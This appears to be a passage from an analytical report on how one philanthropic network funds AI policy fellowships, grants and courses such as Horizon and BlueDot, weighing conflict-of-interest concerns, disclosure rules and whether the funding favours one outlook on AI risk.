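Disclosure is also uneven. A senator must report who pays a fellow, and how much, when the fellowship starts, every quarter, and when it ends. The House requires no such report, according to POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*. POGO examined 442 Senate reports from 2016 to 2018 and found that about 14% omitted the source of the pay. Even a complete report can name only the fellowship programme and not its donors, so a report on a Horizon fellow could satisfy the Senate without mentioning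 Good Ventures. This omission is much of what Skaggs complained about.

POGO had two fellows in Congress when it published those findings, so it does not object to all outside pay. It published each fellow's stipend and barred the fellows from working on issues that would benefit POGO. Horizon names its fellows and their hosts on its website, and Bordelon used those pages in his reporting. But Horizon would find a ban like POGO's much harder to adopt if "benefit" included the donor's policy goals, because most of its fellows come to Washington to work on AI or biotechnology.

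### The GAIN AI Act

The Washington Examiner's 2025 article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* focuses on exports of advanced chips. Many effective altruists support limiting sales to China, partly because of its military use of AI. The Examiner found Horizon profiles of two fellows who had worked on export controls, one with the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the other at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

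Its main example is Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana whose office had hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. Legislators then added it to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. The Examiner asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill and got no answer. No published evidence shows that the fellow did.

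Alternatively, Banks may be one of the national-security conservatives who support chip controls for their own reasons. Before drafting the bill, his office worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. But the fellow was already in the office when it wrote them, so the letters can't show that Banks's interest predated the fellow's arrival.

Horizon's matching process makes this kind of inference unreliable. Fellows choose which offices to approach, and someone who cares about chip exports is likely to approach a senator who already wants to restrict them. Offices with Horizon fellows could then produce more export-control bills than other offices even if the fellows changed nothing. Drafts or emails showing who proposed the main provisions, or a clear change in Banks's position after the fellow arrived, would be much better evidence.

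The Washington Examiner counts nine Horizon placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The conservative Heritage Foundation has also recruited fellows. A person close to Horizon told the paper that some fellows are sceptical of effective altruism and export controls, and some have published essays against heavy AI regulation. This is good evidence that Horizon doesn't serve one party, but it is a weaker answer to the conflict-of-interest argument, because a donor who wants lasting influence on AI policy has reason to support people in both parties. There is a separate dispute about how far fellows and other entrants share the funder's outlook.

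### The funder's ties to AI companies

Stretton's reference to the AI industry is inaccurate if it means that AI companies employ the fellows, but the funder has close connections to those companies. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and received no shares in return. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. When Bordelon wrote, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, the funder's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

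Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and Moskovitz promised to give any return on the investment to philanthropy. In 2025 Moskovitz transferred the Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) says he did so to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

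The transfer deals with the concern about personal profit, but a charity that holds Anthropic shares still has more to give away when Anthropic does well. The $40 billion a year that Stan's article links to AI stock-market listings would depend on AI companies' success in the same way, on a far larger scale. If that money arrives, more of the funding for AI policy training will come from the success of the companies that the policy is meant to govern.

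That doesn't show which policies would serve the donors' financial interest. Raji argued that licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors that couldn't meet the requirements. Levine replied that such rules would burden the largest developers and spare smaller ones, whose systems are less dangerous. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing in 2023 because it "looks like picking winners", which is some evidence against the theory that the network wanted licensing for Anthropic's benefit.

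Chip controls are a better example for the critics. Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep them, and the GAIN AI Act would give priority to customers that include American AI developers. But people worried about Chinese military AI would support the same controls even if they owned no shares. A rule that slowed development at every leading company would better distinguish a financial motive from the charity's stated purpose, since it could serve that purpose while lowering the value of the charity's stake.

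### Official scrutiny and the shortage of staff

Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the issue in July 2024 by writing to the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Transportation. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* describes the letters. He asked who was working there under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and what they were working on, and noted that agencies don't have to report such assignments to the Office of Personnel Management.

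The letter to the Commerce Department, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, accuses Moskovitz of paying fellows in AI roles at three federal bodies. It cites a New York Post article for this and doesn't name Horizon. Later that year Cruz also asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign groups, including GovAI, should have registered as foreign agents, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024).

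The Washington Examiner returned to the subject in April 2026 with documents about Ben Buchanan, who helped design the chip controls. The Biden White House had brought him in from CSET under the Act. Georgetown University paid his salary and the federal government reimbursed the university, unlike in a Horizon placement. The government can therefore use the Act to bring in an outside expert without a donor paying for the work.

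Congress could do something similar by employing more specialists itself. POGO cites a Brookings Institution count showing that House offices lost 3,040 staff between 1979 and 2015. Irwin (2026) reports in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* that, as late as October 2026, no House member appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Moran, a Republican, planned to hire the first. Zwetsloot also wants permanent specialists in government, partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower it, and hopes that fellowships like Horizon's will one day be unnecessary.

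Some offices have put their Horizon fellows on the public payroll. The Senate Commerce Committee, for example, hired its AI fellow full-time. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment by a group that advises donors, found that every fellow who had finished the programme by then had stayed in policy or public service. The Examiner treats such jobs as a sign of Horizon's lasting influence, while Horizon's supporters count them as its main success. Fellows hired this way no longer depend on the donor for their salary, though the donor's money may still be the reason they got the job instead of someone else.

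## The objection that the route favours one outlook

Critics say that people who enter AI governance through these programmes tend to expect very powerful AI soon and fear that it could cause a catastrophe. Funders may be selecting people who already believe this, or courses and friendships may be persuading people who didn't. Some newcomers may also have doubts but keep quiet, because the same donor funds their training, their grant and perhaps their next job. Critics often treat these explanations as one, though they call for different remedies. A more varied reading list, for example, does little good if funders have already turned away people with doubts.

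### Who gets a place

Coefficient Giving says it prefers to give career grants to people who have "deeply engaged" with global catastrophic risk or the long-term future. Applicants must also show that they have thought about how their career could reduce such risks or otherwise improve the long-term future. BlueDot Impact doesn't require a conventional AI safety background for its career grants, but it wants a "credible connection to catastrophic-risk reduction".

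Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, offered money for research, training programmes and general support. Proposed work had to be likely to have major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI, and the funder said that applicants who knew its perspective would probably have better odds. But it expected many strong applicants to hold views that "differ significantly" from those of most of its AI staff, and it welcomed proposals from across the political spectrum.

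A funder that pays only for work on catastrophic risk from AI has taken a side on priorities before anyone applies. People disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and about whether preventing one should take priority over harms that AI already causes. Every funder restricts its subject, but a cancer charity can reject research on heart disease without being accused of bias because nobody disputes that cancer is a serious harm.

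Whether Open Philanthropy has also restricted applicants' outlook depends on who could still win a grant. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe but thinks a pause in development would make it more likely could have applied to the governance call. So could someone who thinks the risk is tiny and wants to test the evidence for it, because the funder's examples of suitable research included "examining the strength of the evidence" for important claims about risk. A researcher who thinks the worst harm is discrimination by systems that employers and police already use would have been out of scope.

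The career programme is less open to sceptics. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is negligible would struggle to explain honestly how their career could reduce it. They could propose to work on pandemics instead, but not to spend a career arguing that people worry too much about AI. The career criteria therefore come closer to restricting applicants' outlook than the governance call did, since the call mainly restricted the subject.

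Some of the selection is subtler. In the governance call, the funder looked for "reasoning transparency", meaning that people show how they reached a conclusion and how sure they are, and for people who are "scope sensitive", giving larger problems more weight. These are sensible qualities to want in someone who studies policy. Effective altruists also prize and practise them, so an applicant from that movement will know how to display them.

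Outside critics object to the definition of catastrophe. *Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that the AI safety field doesn't count anti-Black racism or other discrimination as catastrophic enough to address, and that its idea of catastrophe has shaped the safety frameworks that leading AI developers publish. The paper also traces the field's ideas to eugenics, as do Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, two prominent critics whom it follows on this point. That history is weak evidence of what a present-day applicant believes, but the complaint about scope doesn't depend on it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider a much broader definition, under which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems counts as AI safety. This definition would include the discrimination researcher, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that it conflicts with how people in the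 field tend to talk.

*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) sets out a related criticism, that alignment researchers are mostly highly educated white men from a few elite institutions and therefore overlook problems that other people would notice. Open Philanthropy encourages women and people of colour to apply for its grants. Governance programmes also recruit from more professions than technical alignment does, including the lawyers, treaty experts and security specialists on Hazell's list. But people in different professions can still share the same view of AI, so recruiting from more of them only partly answers the criticism.

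The best evidence that the funder can recognise good work outside its own network comes from a different team, Effective Giving & Careers, which in 2026 invited proposals from organisations that help people move into high-impact careers. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) reports that the team received 474 applications, after putting the chance of receiving more than 40 at 25%. It had planned to spend about $5 million but awarded about $13.1 million to 28 organisations. It had expected most of the fundable proposals to look like effective altruist career programmes, but many of the strongest came from well outside the movement, and several came from organisations it hadn't known about.

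Many of those grants were for work in global health, where an applicant needs no unusual beliefs about the future to share the funder's goals, so the result is little evidence of how the funder treats sceptics in AI governance. It does show how many good applicants a funder can miss by relying on the people it knows. Months before these results came out, the AI governance team had closed its open call, partly so that staff could spend more time finding gaps to fill themselves. Staff who look for grantees are likely to start with people they already know. The team says it will probably hold more open calls, but it hasn't decided when.

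### How the field passes on its ideas

Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, began studying the AI safety field with colleagues at Princeton in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was funding it heavily. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024) asked how the field develops and maintains an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They analysed web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions.

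They concluded that recruitment and research reinforce each other. In their example, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of machines more intelligent than people), and follows debates on the forums, which help the student choose a career. The student then takes a job building language models and reads safety research on the same forums in the evenings.

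Later writers have drawn on the study for different purposes. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls it an ethnography and uses it to warn of intellectual monoculture in a field that relies heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes a code of conduct under which researchers would publish their materials so that outsiders could challenge them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's drawbacks by building their own intellectual world, but may have given up some of academia's strengths.

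Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue in which the study appeared, made a stronger criticism in the interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024). He described "a funnel that pulls scientists and policy-oriented folks into a very specific ideology" and said that nonprofits linked to effective altruism spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships. Horizon's recorded grants do average about $10 million a year, but that money also pays for fellows in federal agencies and think tanks.

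Ahmed's own account leaves more room for doubt about the funnel, because it shows that people can join the community, or take its money, without accepting its beliefs. In Overthink's podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, she said that most of the people she had interviewed were earnest, and that not all of them identified as effective altruists or believed in longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a major moral priority. Some people had told her, while wearing the movement's merchandise, that they simply liked the community. She also told Hendrix that some computer science professors had taken Bankman-Fried's money as an ordinary research grant, without looking into the ideas behind it.

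The study explains how an idea could spread through the field, but it doesn't measure how many people change their minds. It is also mainly about AI safety as a whole, so BlueDot's governance course is a more direct test of what newcomers to policy work learn.

### What BlueDot assigns

One online copy of the course's reading list, *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, includes a piece by Holden Karnofsky on what AI companies should do and another by Luke Muehlhauser on US policy. Both worked at Open Philanthropy, which was funding the course. The list also includes OpenAI's charter and Katja Grace's argument for considering a slowdown.

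The current list includes more authors, though many of them work on advanced AI and its risks. BlueDot Impact assigns material from METR and the research group Epoch AI on measuring what models can do. Its unit on rapid AI progress opens with a scenario of an "intelligence explosion" written by Forethought, and also includes work from OpenAI and from CSET, whose main funder was Open Philanthropy.

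No unit in the course outline is about labour or discrimination. When prospective participants ask whether this is a course in AI ethics, BlueDot Impact answers that it focuses on frontier AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Earlier versions gave ethics at least some space. The recordings in BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Fundamentals* include a summary of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which all 193 member states had adopted. By April 2025, BlueDot Impact's *Governance Course* presented its material as a way to understand how to "reduce extreme risks", though it acknowledged much uncertainty and debate.

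The course does cover corporate accountability. Its outline includes a session called "Beyond Corporate Promises", and participants study whether companies must report security breaches. BlueDot Impact's list of optional readings includes Weil's argument that AI developers shouldn't pay the people who check their work. Weil would make developers buy liability insurance and let the insurers assess them. But these readings mostly concern accountability for dangerous systems. A participant could finish the course without considering, for instance, how AI companies treat the low-paid workers who label their training data, one of the present harms that Ahmed raised.

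BlueDot also assigns direct challenges to common views in the field. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, which draws on Ahmed's study, objects that people who fear existential risk treat the danger as part of the machine, separate from how anyone uses it. Participants read a version of that objection in the first unit from Krier, who argues that whether a capability is dangerous depends on how people deploy it. An optional reading from BlueDot argues that talk of an "AI race" rests on thin evidence and partly creates the race it describes. In the debate on slowing development, BlueDot asks participants to test their preferred policy against Bostrom's and Belrose's arguments about the downsides of delay.

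The course is narrower in its assumptions. BlueDot Impact tells participants that most of the readings in the acceleration unit "operate within a broader but still contained AI governance paradigm", which assumes that the task is to control who does what with AI. It includes Michael Nielsen's essay to question this assumption. In its *Governance Under Acceleration*, participants take an intelligence explosion as given, though they also consider what they would change if progress proved slower.

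*Debates On Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a course from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, is organised around three rival intellectual communities that disagree about what AI is and what it will do. One of them is the accelerationists, who expect AI to bring dramatic improvements. BlueDot's participants hear a good deal of disagreement about how to govern very powerful AI, but much less about whether very powerful AI is the right place to start. That focus is defensible for a 40-hour course on frontier AI, but it would be a poor choice for someone's only introduction to AI policy.

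### Whether the course changes minds

People can reject the arguments on a one-sided reading list, but some insiders worry that they don't read closely enough to do so. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that members of reading groups may skim the material and leave believing the conclusions without understanding the arguments. Others may notice that they are confused and accept the conclusions anyway. In *aog's Shortform*, a forum user called aog finds people's views on AGI "suspiciously correlated", as if they had spread through social networks and popular writing. But aog adds that this also happens in other fields, and that close intellectual circles often help people develop new ideas.

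The course can also lead people into the wider effective altruism movement. *AI Governance Course (Self-Paced)*, a 2025 entry on the movement's opportunities board, lists greater engagement with effective altruism among the course's benefits. The board's editors evidently saw the course partly as a way into the movement, whether or not BlueDot intended it as one.

No published survey seems to compare participants' beliefs about AI risk before and after the governance course. BlueDot Impact asks them to write down their worldview and how confident they are in it, but only in the last unit, so their answers can't show what the course changed. The nearest substitute is BlueDot's count of its 2022 alignment students. About four-fifths of those who entered AI safety after that course had wanted to before it began. The course may have persuaded the rest, though some would probably have decided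 to do so anyway. On this evidence, selection explains more of the agreement than teaching does, at least among people who go on to work in the field.

### Depending on one funder

Alexandra Souly was a software engineer at Microsoft when she took a BlueDot course and decided to change careers. A grant from the funder let her leave her job and paid for a master's degree at University College London. Cecil Abungu held a grant while working at ILINA, which the funder also supports. Someone could therefore take a course, live on a grant, and then join an employer, all with money from the same funder. During the joint review in 2026, BlueDot might also have helped to assess that person's grant.

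Many people leave this path. Souly, for example, now works for the UK government's AI Security Institute. BlueDot Impact says its alumni work at GovAI, Horizon and Coefficient Giving itself, but also at NATO, the United Nations, the European Commission and several AI companies. Those who stay have more reason to be careful about criticising their funder. A researcher who expects to need its approval next year may decide not to publish a criticism of it, even if nobody there would have minded.

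The funder's career grants are one-off by default, and most last less than a year, with doctorates the main exception. One critic in the field has advised people not to give up a job for a year of this funding, arguing that it comes with conditions that are hard to notice and that a second year may depend on fitting the funder's politics or protecting its reputation. The critic cited causes the funder had stopped supporting, such as the welfare of AI systems, but admitted that much of the explanation was speculation. A member of the funder's staff replied that recipients generally understand that they won't get a renewal, and guessed that most find paid work within a year.

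A one-off grant removes one kind of pressure, since a recipient who expects no renewal can't lose it by speaking out. But the recipient then needs a job within months, and many of the obvious employers depend on the same donor, so the job market creates pressure instead.

More donors would help only if they made their own decisions. In the governance call, Coefficient Giving told applicants that the money might come from Good Ventures or from any of more than 20 other philanthropists who wanted its recommendations. An applicant its staff turned down could lose access to several donors at once. But staff could also recommend a project to another donor when Good Ventures didn't want to fund it.

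Some grant recipients have publicly disagreed with the funder. Robi Rahman, who received a career grant to move from chemical engineering into AI safety, now works at MIRI, which wants a halt to frontier AI development. Coefficient Giving still features him among its past recipients. This suggests that the funder tolerates disagreement about how to address AI risk, though MIRI is, if anything, more worried about catastrophe than the funder is.

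Horizon's fellows are a better test, because some of them reject the fear itself. According to the Washington Examiner, some fellows have published essays criticising the apocalyptic arguments that some effective altruists make about AI. The paper doesn't name the essays or their writers, so it is hard to tell whether this is common or how far the criticism went. Still, these fellows took a salary partly funded by Good Ventures and argued in print against its main reason for working on AI. This may have been easier for them than for a new researcher hoping to join GovAI, because a fellow in Congress can look for a next job in government, where few employers care what Good Ventures thinks.
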